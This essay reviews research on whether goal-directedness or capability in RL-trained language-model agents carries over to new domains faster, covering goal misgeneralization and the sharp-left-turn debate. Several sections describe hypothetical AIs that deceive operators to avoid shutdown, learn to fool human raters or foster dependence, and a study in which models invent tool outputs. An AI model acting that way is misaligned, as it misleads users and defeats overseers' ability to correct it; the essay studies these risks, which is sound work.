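# Does goal-directedness generalize across domains faster than capability?

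## Goal-directedness, goals and capability

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system uses its capabilities to reach a goal, whatever that goal is. Capability is what the system can achieve when it fully tries. Developers usually train an AI agent on a few kinds of task, but the training can also change both properties on other kinds, possibly by different amounts or at different times. AI safety researchers want to know which property spreads sooner and further, because an agent that persists at work it does badly poses different dangers from one that could do the work well but rarely takes the initiative.

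*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) observes that developers train agents on a narrow set of tasks and then deploy them on a far broader range. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that software development makes up only 8.7% of the use of Cowork, the company's agent for office work, while content creation and copywriting make up 16.4%.

### How a language model becomes an agent

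A language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides its development into stages. Pretraining exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and gives it broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts without needing worked examples, and training makes actions more likely when they led to reward.

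The model still only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by building a scaffold, ordinary software that connects the model to the outside world. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold converts incoming information (emails, files, web pages) into input for the model, then finds commands in the model's output and executes them. The commands call tools, such as a browser or a code editor. The model receives the result of each command and outputs the next one.

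*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how RL trains such an agent. The agent receives an instruction *u*. At each step *t*, it produces an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, made up of some reasoning and a command, and the environment returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. This repeats until the agent completes the task or runs out of turns. The environment gives the whole record, called the trajectory τ, a reward *R*(τ) between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible actions in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward.

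A widely used algorithm, GRPO, does this by comparing several attempts at the same task. Each attempt *i* gets an "advantage":

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all *R*) / (standard deviation of all *R*)

Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every action in the two successful attempts has an advantage of about +1.7, and every action in the six failures has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

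The reward doesn't depend on why an attempt succeeded. One attempt may have passed because the agent knew the programming library, and another because it ran the tests once more before stopping, but both get a reward of 1. RL can therefore strengthen skill, persistence or both. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have increasingly turned from imitation to RL since 2024, because fixed examples taught agents too little about exploring and recovering from errors.

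### Leaving the training domain

A domain is a family of tasks that share background knowledge, observations and available actions. For example, an agent trained with RL on software tasks uses knowledge of programming languages, observes error messages and test results, and acts by editing files and running commands. If a user asks it to plan a two-day conference for 200 people, the useful knowledge is about venues, contracts and speakers. The observations are emails that may arrive days late or never, and the actions include paying deposits, which, unlike file edits, the agent can't undo.

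Agents are sometimes asked to organize events. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes how a group of language-model agents paid for a venue, set a date in June 2026 and set up an RSVP page. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the wrong address went onto every flyer.

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the situations a system meets in use come from a different distribution than those it met in training. Liu and colleagues contrast a small shift, in which an agent moves from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, with a larger one, from shopping to mathematics. They complain that much of the reported evidence for generalization in RL comes from shifts like the first. The conference request involves a shift between domains, and transfer is the change in behaviour or performance that software training causes in the new domain.

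### Three things that might carry over

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent can therefore be fully goal-directed at a task it does badly, provided it does as well as its capabilities allow. The paper scores goal-directedness by comparing the agent's actual result with the result it would have achieved by fully using its capabilities. An agent that can estimate a block's height accurately by measuring it many times, but measures once and builds its tower on the poor estimate, falls short in goal-directedness rather than capability.

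Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed were it to try. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a system would do if it tried. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues offer a more practical test, though they call it provisional. Under this test, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, by prompting or by training on a small amount of data, quickly gets it to do the task well. Goal-directedness is a disposition, which some papers call a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles and found that differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in how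 well they performed.

Goal content, the third item, is the outcome the system pursues, as distinct from how strongly it pursues it. Training often doesn't determine which outcome this is. A software agent that reliably earns reward might be pursuing working software, passing tests, or a closed ticket, and as long as the tests are good, these goals lead to the same actions. In the conference case, they lead to different ones. An agent pursuing something like a closed ticket could fill the hall with anyone willing to register.

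The content of a model's goals also makes its goal-directedness harder to measure. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure effort only toward the goal in the prompt, and that fine-tuning may have given a model other goals, such as keeping its answers short. An agent that sends one email about the conference and stops might be strongly directed toward the goal of being brief.

Skill and persistence are also hard to separate. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after RL by putting both versions in identical situations and grading their next action. The RL version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. After the researchers injected an error, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7%. From such error states, it completed the coding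 task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original model. The paper calls recovery from errors and resilience over long tasks "capabilities". By the definitions used here they look mixed, because an agent has to both keep working after a setback and know what to do next. The graded actions suggest that at least some of the gain was skill, since merely continuing would not have made the next action better.

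### Four outcomes

Treat goal-directedness and capability, for the moment, as things that either carry over to the conference or don't.

If both goal-directedness and capability generalize to event planning, the agent compares venues, negotiates a contract, notices that the date clashes with a public holiday and finds a replacement when a speaker withdraws. The user still has to find out which goal the agent is pursuing.

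If only goal-directedness carries over, the agent works persistently but organises the conference badly. It writes to sixty venues, pays a deposit on a hall that seats ninety, and when a hotel turns down its booking, tries the next hotel with the same wrong dates. If only capability carries over, the agent can do every part of the job when the user sets each one separately, but given the whole job, it requests one quote, drafts a passable programme and reports that it has finished. If neither carries over, the agent produces a generic checklist with errors in it.

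Three of these four outcomes end without a decent conference, so failure alone is weak evidence of which one has occurred. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may come from limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. Real agents will fall between the four cases, with some of each property carrying over, so it makes sense to ask which carries over faster.

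### What "faster" can mean

One property may generalize faster than the other by appearing in new domains *earlier in training*, by extending *further from the training domain* to tasks that have less in common with software, or by having *a larger transfer share*. The transfer share is the gain in untrained domains divided by the gain in the trained one.

The three readings can lead to different answers. The invented figures below show the software agent's gains over the same model before training, in points on a 100-point scale for each property. They also cover a more remote domain, running a greenhouse through sensors and valves.

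| | Software, end of training | Conference, early in training | Conference, end of training | Greenhouse, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | +20 | +6 | +10 | 0 |
| Capability | +40 | 0 | +10 | +4 |

Goal-directedness generalizes earlier, since it has already risen at the conference while capability there has not. Capability generalizes further, since only capability has risen in the greenhouse. Goal-directedness also carries over a larger share of its gain in software. Its average gain in the two untrained domains is 5 points, which is 25% of its 20-point gain in software, while capability's is 7 points, or 17.5% of its 40-point gain. If software training had raised goal-directedness by 60 points and everything else had stayed the same, its share would be 8%, lower than capability's, but it would still have generalized earlier.

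Each reading needs different evidence. Measuring timing requires tests throughout training, because a single test at the end can mislead. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that performance in unseen environments fell as RL continued, even while scores in the trained domain rose. Measuring distance depends on a ranking of domains by how far they lie from the original. The share cancels out the units, so a point of goal-directedness need not be equivalent to a point of capability, but it becomes unstable when the gain in the trained domain is small.

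A published index similar to the transfer share shows how unstable such a ratio can be. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics, measuring both as percentages of the starting score, whereas the transfer share uses points. Two of the paper's fine-tuned models ended with almost the same average on other reasoning tasks, 45.3 and 45.2. The index was 69% for one and 742% for the other, largely because the model with the higher index had improved so little in mathematics.

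### Two ways to fail in a new domain

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in that situation.

Capability misgeneralization occurs when a system "acts incompetently" in a new situation (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*). The conference agent does this when it misreads the contract and books a hall for the wrong week, whatever goal it was pursuing.

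Shah and colleagues show that the same agent can lose its capability in one new situation and, in another, keep its capability but pursue the wrong goal. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the second kind of failure in a video game, where the agent still solved the levels but no longer went for the coin.

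These experiments and much of the published debate compare capability with the *intended goal*, not with goal-directedness. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its capability and goal-directedness but pursues the wrong goal, as when it skilfully follows the wrong bot. The agent that could have organised the conference but stopped after one email shows neither goal misgeneralization nor a failure of capability.

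There are four views on whether goal-directedness or capability generalizes first. The first is that goal-directedness does, so the software agent would keep trying to organize conferences before it was able to run one. The second is that capability does, and in the best-known version of this view, capability generalizes but the intended goal does not. The third is that the two generalize together. The fourth is that goal-directedness stays local, so the agent would still pursue goals persistently in software but would be no more driven than before in other domains.

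## The view that goal-directedness spreads first

The strongest case that goal-directedness spreads first has four premises:

1. Pursuing a goal rests on a few habits that are the same everywhere: keep the objective in view, break it into steps, check the result, retry after a failure, and act instead of stopping.
2. Almost every training environment rewards these habits, while each rewards different knowledge.
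3. A pretrained model already represents how agents behave, so training may only have to change what the model does by default.
4. Competence in a new domain needs facts and skills that training elsewhere doesn't supply.

A thousand coding tasks can reward an agent for checking its work without teaching it that a hotel usually holds a block of rooms only until a cut-off date. The agent could then recheck every booking and still lose the rooms because it didn't know about the deadline.

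Hardly anyone states this exact claim. People who write about how agents generalize mostly ask whether goals or agency spread at all, not whether they spread before capability does. Some people do defend the claim's separate premises.

### Broadly scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues defend a similar view. They call a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long timeframes, at large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. They expect such goals to arise mostly when a model generalizes beyond its fine-tuning data. They argue that a model that does this has probably learned high-level concepts that still apply in new situations. Its goals probably consist of the same sort of concepts, so they should carry over too. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French.

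They also argue from simplicity. Training tends to favour solutions that a network can represent simply, and "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, a software agent might learn "finish what the user asked for" without restricting it to code, and that goal would apply to organizing a conference as well as fixing a bug. Developers might also produce broad goals directly, by training on long tasks such as running a large organization.

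All this is relevant to how far goals generalize, but it doesn't show that they generalize further than capability. The argument from concepts starts with a model that already performs well in new situations. InstructGPT's instruction-following, for example, spread to French, which the model could already write before fine-tuning. The argument also concerns goal content more than goal-directedness. A model could keep the goal of following instructions when asked to plan an event, yet give up after sending one email.

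Forum debates about RL come closer to the question of general agency. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that RL would turn language models into reliable tools for fixed tasks but that they would fail badly outside those tasks. One commenter replied that training on many diverse environments should produce "general-purpose agency skills". Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only enough for agents to stay on track for a fixed length of time, and expected each extension of that time to require steeply more computing power. Both treated staying on track over long tasks as the main ability models still lacked. On that account, agency lags behind knowledge, which is the opposite of the view that goal-directedness spreads first, though the commenter's optimism about diverse training fits premise 2 well.

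Surge AI, a company that sells training data, states premises 1 and 2 most plainly when it writes that "every agent runs the same underlying loop". Its blog post gives the analogy of a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code. The engineer has learned no Python in that time, but has learned a lot about tracking how one change upsets everything else.

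### Habits or skills?

The company supports the analogy with an experiment. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open-weight model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering. After the training, the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

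Some of the habits changed more. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, and started testing earlier. It kept editing after a test had passed in 12.9% of runs, up from 5.9%. It also reread less, with repeated material falling from 22.5% to 14.3% of what it retrieved.

The 36-point gain in testing, beside a 6-point gain in success, fits the view but supports it less than it seems to, because the two gains are in different units. Ritchie and colleagues counted tests only in the software runs, so a transfer share can be calculated only for success, which rose 5.8 points in software against 17.5 on held-out office tasks, or 33%. Before RL, the model also learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have copied working habits that Kimi had picked up from coding. The results come from one model and one training run.

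The larger difficulty is that Ritchie and colleagues call these habits capabilities. They group them under "goal-directed execution", which they describe as the ability to stay on track. If the habits are capabilities, the experiment shows capability spreading, and premise 1 no longer supports the view.

Their own cases seem to include failures of both goal-directedness and capability. In one, the task was to calculate how often homepage clicks led to store views. The original model divided the numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, noted that this was strange and carried on. It had evidence of the mistake and didn't use it, which looks like a lapse in goal-directedness. In another, the original model threw out spreadsheet cells because they contained formulas instead of numbers, while the trained model reopened the workbook to read the calculated values. That difference seems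 to come at least partly from knowing how spreadsheets work.

The definition that Everitt and colleagues use suggests instructing the original model to test its work before finishing. If it then tests as well as the trained model, training changed a disposition, but if it runs the wrong tests or misreads the results, training taught a skill. Ritchie and colleagues compared both versions under the same prompt, which leaves either possibility open. My guess is that training did some of each, but the view requires the change in disposition to be a large part of the effect.

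### What training rewards

*Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, offers a reason why shared habits might gain from every domain. According to the essay, RL strengthens the parts of a network that were active in rewarded attempts and leaves inactive parts alone. The parts a model uses to check its work are active in both spreadsheet and coding tasks, but the parts it uses to recall Python syntax are active in only some tasks. If the office tasks were divided evenly among their 27 categories, a trick that worked in one category could earn reward on about 4% of the tasks, while a habit of checking could earn it on all of them.

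Environments vary more than this suggests. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 RL environments, found that physical simulators mostly require control and planning, while web navigation and healthcare mostly require deduction. Breaking an objective into written steps does little to help a simulated robot learn to walk.

The same habit can also help in one domain and lose money in another. Retrying has almost no downside when the agent is running a test suite, so RL on software rewards it strongly, but an agent that retries a deposit may pay twice. Software training could therefore teach something narrower than persistence, such as "run the tests again", which has no obvious counterpart when the agent is waiting for a caterer to answer an email.

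### What pretraining already supplies

Human writing is full of people who plan, check and try again, and representing their goals would help a model predict what they write. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models do represent the goals of the people whose text they imitate. If so, training might only need to make the model pursue goals in the same way by default, which should take little data.

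In the most striking example, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *LIMI*) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.5 on 78 demonstrations of software and research work. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of long tasks of those two kinds, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 demonstrations from another coding dataset raised the score only to 47.8%.

The 78 demonstrations may not have simply changed GLM-4.5's default to pursuing goals. Its developers had already trained it for agentic work before the experiment. The demonstrations were also long, averaging 42,400 tokens (pieces of words), or about 3.3 million in all. Training on 7,610 demonstrations of web tasks lowered the score to 36.7%, which is odd if almost any example of an agent at work can change the default. On other benchmarks, without the command-line tools used in training, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%,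 though several of those benchmarks ask for short pieces of code and leave little room for persistence.

*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* gives a reason to doubt the premise. During pretraining, a model only predicts text and never influences what it sees next. The essay argues that models develop new circuits once later training lets them act, which would make agency more than a default that training changes. It also notes that fine-tuning barely alters a network's weights, so the new circuits may rely heavily on old ones.

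Even if premise 3 is true, similar reasoning applies to capability. A model that has read enough to represent how a determined organizer behaves has probably also read about room blocks, catering and speaker contracts, so it may be competent almost as soon as it starts trying. By Shah and colleagues' tuning test, it would then have had the capability before training, and training would only have revealed it. Ritchie and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own result, training on office work may have made the model more reliable at using what it knew about software from pretraining.

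So the premise implies that both goal-directedness and competence should generalize easily. The view that goal-directedness spreads first is most plausible in domains that pretraining data barely covers.

### What training elsewhere can't supply

Such domains exist. Another commenter under *A Bear Case* points out that building a company or a new system depends on many interconnected facts about its people, constraints and software that aren't on the internet. For example, an agent can't learn which of a firm's two finance managers will approve a conference deposit by reading about conferences.

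An agent's ability to search for good actions can carry over to a new task even when its knowledge of the task doesn't. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a tic-tac-toe program that looks at the rules and uses minimax, a method that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. If the game changed so that three in a row lost, the program would play well immediately if given the new rules. With the old rules, it would search just as thoroughly but steer towards defeat. *General agents need world models* makes the general point that when an agent plans with a model of its environment, the model's accuracy limits how well the agent can perform.

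The behaviour of AI companies offers indirect support. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build RL environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel observes that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. If competence transferred easily between skills, companies would have less reason to buy training for each one. They might still buy it if transfer were partial, because training a skill directly would produce a working product sooner.

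Test scores only partly fit the view. Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other domains. This supports premise 4. But if mathematical training had spread useful habits, scores elsewhere should have risen at least a little. Perhaps solving a self-contained problem exercises few of the habits that a long task needs, in which case premise 2 covers fewer environments than "almost every" implies. Premise 4 is also too strong as it stands, because success in software rose in the office-work experiment without any software training. Training elsewhere can therefore supply part of the competence, if only by getting the model to use what it knows.

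### What the view predicts

The main prediction of this view is that agents in unfamiliar domains will try hard and fail. After training on software tasks, an agent working in a company's private booking system should take more actions, retry more often and give up less, while its success rate barely changes. A larger share of its failures should come from mistakes rather than from stopping early. If the agent is tested at intervals during training, its persistence in the new domain should rise before its success rate does.

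Little published work tests this view directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed three studies of agency and found no evidence in them that agency generalizes without explicit retraining or instruction.

The closest match to try-and-fail is in *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which gave models requests that required a particular tool, such as a clock, but withheld the tool. The right response was to say that the tool was missing. After RL on tool use, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, invented a tool or its output in 90.2% of cases, up from 34.8%. Its score on a separate test of real tool use rose much less, from 13.6 to 23.5. RL on school mathematics, without any tools, also steadily raised the rate of invention.

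Here, readiness to act spread from mathematics to tools and reached a domain where the action was useless. It is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. A model that makes up the time of day hasn't used its capabilities to find out the time. If it had fully used them, it would have told the user that it had no clock. Mathematics training may have taught the model to always produce an answer, because every problem in the training set had one.

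When Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without requiring the model to write out its reasoning first, invention rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step matters more than RL itself. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, which may explain some of the difference in invention.

The premises also imply that the gap should be widest in domains that public text barely covers and narrow in those, like event planning, that have many published guides. Training on more kinds of task should widen the gap, because each new kind reinforces the same shared habits but adds only its own knowledge. Supplying the missing facts should close it. An agent that works hard in the private booking system but fails for lack of knowledge should do much better with a manual, whereas one that fails because it stops early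 should gain little.

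## The view that capability spreads and the intended goal does not

The best-known statement of this view is Soares's *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), which argues that an AI's capabilities generalize better than its alignment. In this debate, an AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Soares is therefore comparing capability with the content of an AI's goals, and predicts that only capability will generalize to domains far from training.

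### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. The AI wouldn't need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first being selected for skill at building rockets. Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn" and predicts that alignment will fail during it. He argues that the AI doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their brains.

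Soares illustrates the danger with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI starts to perform well far outside those games. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because the AI can't achieve its goal while switched off. It may deceive the operators to stay on.

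Soares's explanation is that good capabilities form an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so AIs that start out different converge on the same general competence. That competence doesn't determine what an AI uses it for, and no similar force pulls the AI towards the goal its developers intended.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares expects AIs to get good at answering moral questions before the sharp left turn, so doesn't find that progress reassuring. Soares admits that sceptics are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so could AIs that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but Soares doesn't specify those levels in the essay.

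### Why mistakes get corrected and goals don't

Soares mostly states the position rather than arguing for it. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute colleague Yudkowsky, gives more of the reasoning. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and "reality hits back". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, then corrects whatever produced the bad prediction. But many goals can fit the training cases equally well, and nothing penalizes a goal that goes wrong only in other cases.

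Suppose the software agent from earlier believes that a hotel will hold rooms for its conference without a deposit. When the hotel releases the rooms, the agent learns that it was wrong. Now suppose the agent's goal is something like getting the ticket closed, and it fills the hall with people who have no interest in the subject. The ticket closes, so the agent has made no mistake by the standard of that goal.

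Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which works because the world has a regular structure, and that alignment has no such core. Getting a capable AI to accept correction is especially difficult because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it learns the general rules, then asking it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might survive on problems like those in training but would probably break on very different ones.

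One objection is that developers can correct a model's goals too, since they train it on human ratings and a model that pursues the wrong goal should get worse ratings. Yudkowsky answers that raters make systematic errors, so a model can score well by learning what fools them. Raters also see only some of what a model does, whereas a hotel will correct a false belief about deposits whether or not anyone is supervising the model. The difference between the two kinds of feedback seems real, but its importance depends on how closely people supervise the AI.

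Training on values doesn't always generalize, even in current models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on aligned rather than misaligned documents made no substantial difference to its alignment in realistic chat and agent tests.

### General competence helps with every task

*Some Reasons Alignment Doesn't Generalise Well* (Bushnaq, 2026) develops the argument in two directions. The first is that being smart reduces almost any loss, the number that measures how badly a model is doing in training, so developers can design a training environment badly and still get a smarter model. If they accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, it would do worse on the weather than they had hoped but would still know more than before. Even a model that cheats its grader may have to become smarter to do so.

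Good values don't reduce the loss as reliably as capability does. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its mathematics training wondering whether it should be doing mathematics. A model with a stranger motive that made it happy to solve ten million calculus problems would waste less effort and score slightly better. Similarly, if human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training will favour agreeableness. In these cases the goal is already wrong in the training domain.

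The strength of this argument depends on how sensitive training is to such small differences. Bushnaq cites no experiment in which a few stray thoughts about ethics made a model lose its good values. A model that starts with humanlike values from pretraining might keep them if the alternatives score only a little better. But RL on long tasks gives models more room to find strategies their developers never considered, which makes it harder to guess which values will score best.

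Bushnaq's second argument concerns how a model can repair a slightly broken capability after training. For example, a quirk in the training data might teach a model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. If the model later designs a suspension bridge and its simulation gives absurd results, it can trace the error back to the logarithm, recalculate, and learn to distrust its first instinct.

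A model might learn to be nice but also to make people depend on it, because raters responded well to that behaviour. Even if it noticed this about itself, it would use its existing desires to decide whether to change, including its desire for people to depend on it. It would correct itself reliably only if it already wanted to have the values its developers intended, and the developers would first have to instil that desire.

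This second argument looks stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on fine details of how training selects between motives. Its weak point is the assumption that a desire to be corrected is hard to instil. An AI with a rough but dominant wish to do what its developers meant could ask them about the parts it had got wrong.

### Did humans take a sharp left turn?

Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they invented contraception rather than adopting fitness as their goal.

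Bushnaq notes that people today correct an inherited response that gets in the way of what they want, but not a want that no longer increases their genetic fitness. Adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but can hurt a student in a mathematics exam, so students learn to stay calm. Sex leads to children less reliably than it used to, yet few people think their desire for it needs fixing.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason specific to evolution. On Pope's rough estimate, a brain makes about two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the genome only once. In most species, what individuals learn is lost when they die. Human culture preserves some of it. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

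AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers spend most of their computing power on training a model directly, whereas during evolution each brain went through billions of steps of learning and nearly all of that learning was lost. Pope accepts that AI could improve quickly by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, and considers gathering data the riskier of the two for alignment. But neither would repeat what happened to humans, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden failure of alignment.

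Pope also disputes the comparison between early and modern humans. Each child learns afresh from rewards built into the brain, and genetic fitness isn't one of them. A person raised in a modern city is therefore more like a new model trained on different data than an old model put in a new situation.

If Pope is right, human history gives little reason to expect a *sudden* transition. The argument about feedback still holds, because even if the transition took twenty years, contact with reality would correct an AI's beliefs but not its goals.

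*Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient Descent*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes the breeding of dogs from wolves as a better comparison for AI training. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and decide which behaviour to reward, much as AI developers do, and most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. Language models also have an advantage over dogs, since they can represent concepts such as human welfare, which a dog's genome can't. The essay concedes that even friendly dogs might make poor rulers if they became superintelligent, because they could replace humans with ideal owners who had more time to play.

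Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly, but think this makes matters worse. They argue that natural selection had to build the human brain from a genome of about 750 megabytes, so it strongly favoured simple solutions, and a simple way to make people who look like good friends is to make people who are good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that behaves like a friend but isn't one.

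That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects AIs to acquire human kindness in the way humans did. But it also weakens the human precedent, because the more AI training differs from evolution, the less we can learn from human history about which properties of an AI will carry over. The human case shows that capability can spread further than the goal a training process selected for, but one species is poor evidence of how often that happens.

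### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. The essay starts from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback, where one model writes answers and another, the reward model, scores them. The conjecture is that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers.

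Millidge gives several reasons to expect this. Reward models work well even when they are small additions to a much larger network. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. A judge can handle uncertainty by treating anything unfamiliar as bad, while an agent that must achieve something has to explore in the right places. People constantly discuss what they value, so a language model can learn human values from ordinary text. Lastly, young children know what they want, and notice when they aren't getting it, long before they are good at getting it.

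In the conference case, an agent might recognise that a hall full of people who came for the free lunch isn't what the user wanted, even if it doesn't know how to attract the right audience. The same reasoning could apply to dangerous technologies, since someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one.

But judging outcomes is itself a capability. An agent could tell good conferences from bad ones and still try only to fill the hall, whoever registers. Most of Millidge's reasons therefore show that one capability spreads further than another. They support a conclusion about the agent's goals only if its judgement of what people want also guides its actions.

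Developers try to make that connection by using the judge's scores as rewards. Millidge acknowledges that an agent might find outcomes that the judge wrongly scores highly, especially if the agent is much more powerful than the judge and nothing restrains it. Millidge also admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from learned habit. Soares's argument is about this connection, so it could be right even if Millidge is right that judging is easy.

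The remark about children comes closest to addressing goal-directedness. A toddler may try for ten minutes to reach a biscuit on a high shelf and fail. The toddler seems to pursue a goal before it has the ability to achieve it, but the goal is the toddler's own, and nobody trained the toddler in one domain and tested it in another.

### How long the AI works alone

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to how much an AI does without human involvement. Byrnes describes progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do this in any field would keep discovering options that nobody had considered when training it.

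The AI would remain capable through these changes, because the loop works wherever the world is orderly enough to test ideas. But its goals would have to apply to choices that no developer had anticipated. Millidge's argument is strong if people take part in every turn of the loop and can say what they think of each new option, but Soares's becomes more plausible if the AI runs the loop alone for a long time.

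Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns, they are eating ice cream, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. The results surprise Ev even though she thought about her design, which natural selection does not do.

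Ev might not be disappointed, since most people still want children and humanity hasn't died out, as some participants in the debate point out. The story doesn't settle what Ev ultimately wanted, so it shows only that a designer's choices can have unforeseen results. AI developers can also watch their creations more closely than Ev did.

Byrnes considers three hopes: that people will stay in the loop, that an AI's good motives will last without human involvement, and that developers will shape those motives more precisely than Ev could. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about all three but rules none of them out. Byrnes argues that people will have reasons to build AIs that work alone, since an AI can't run a company if it can't keep figuring out new things.

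In 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models couldn't run the full loop to any significant degree. They could notice a bad idea during a conversation, but noticing it didn't change what they permanently knew. So their good behaviour couldn't show what would happen to an AI that did run the loop. One commenter replied that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that align one should mostly work on the next. Byrnes answered that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, so an AI could change a lot between one training run and the next.

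### A wrong goal still has to be pursued

The debate is about which outcome an AI will pursue, and most participants assume it will pursue one. In Soares's scenario, the AI deceives its operators because avoiding shutdown helps it reach its goal. An AI with the same goal but little inclination to act on it would have no particular reason to deceive them. The sharp left turn is therefore dangerous only if goal-directedness generalizes to new domains along with capability.

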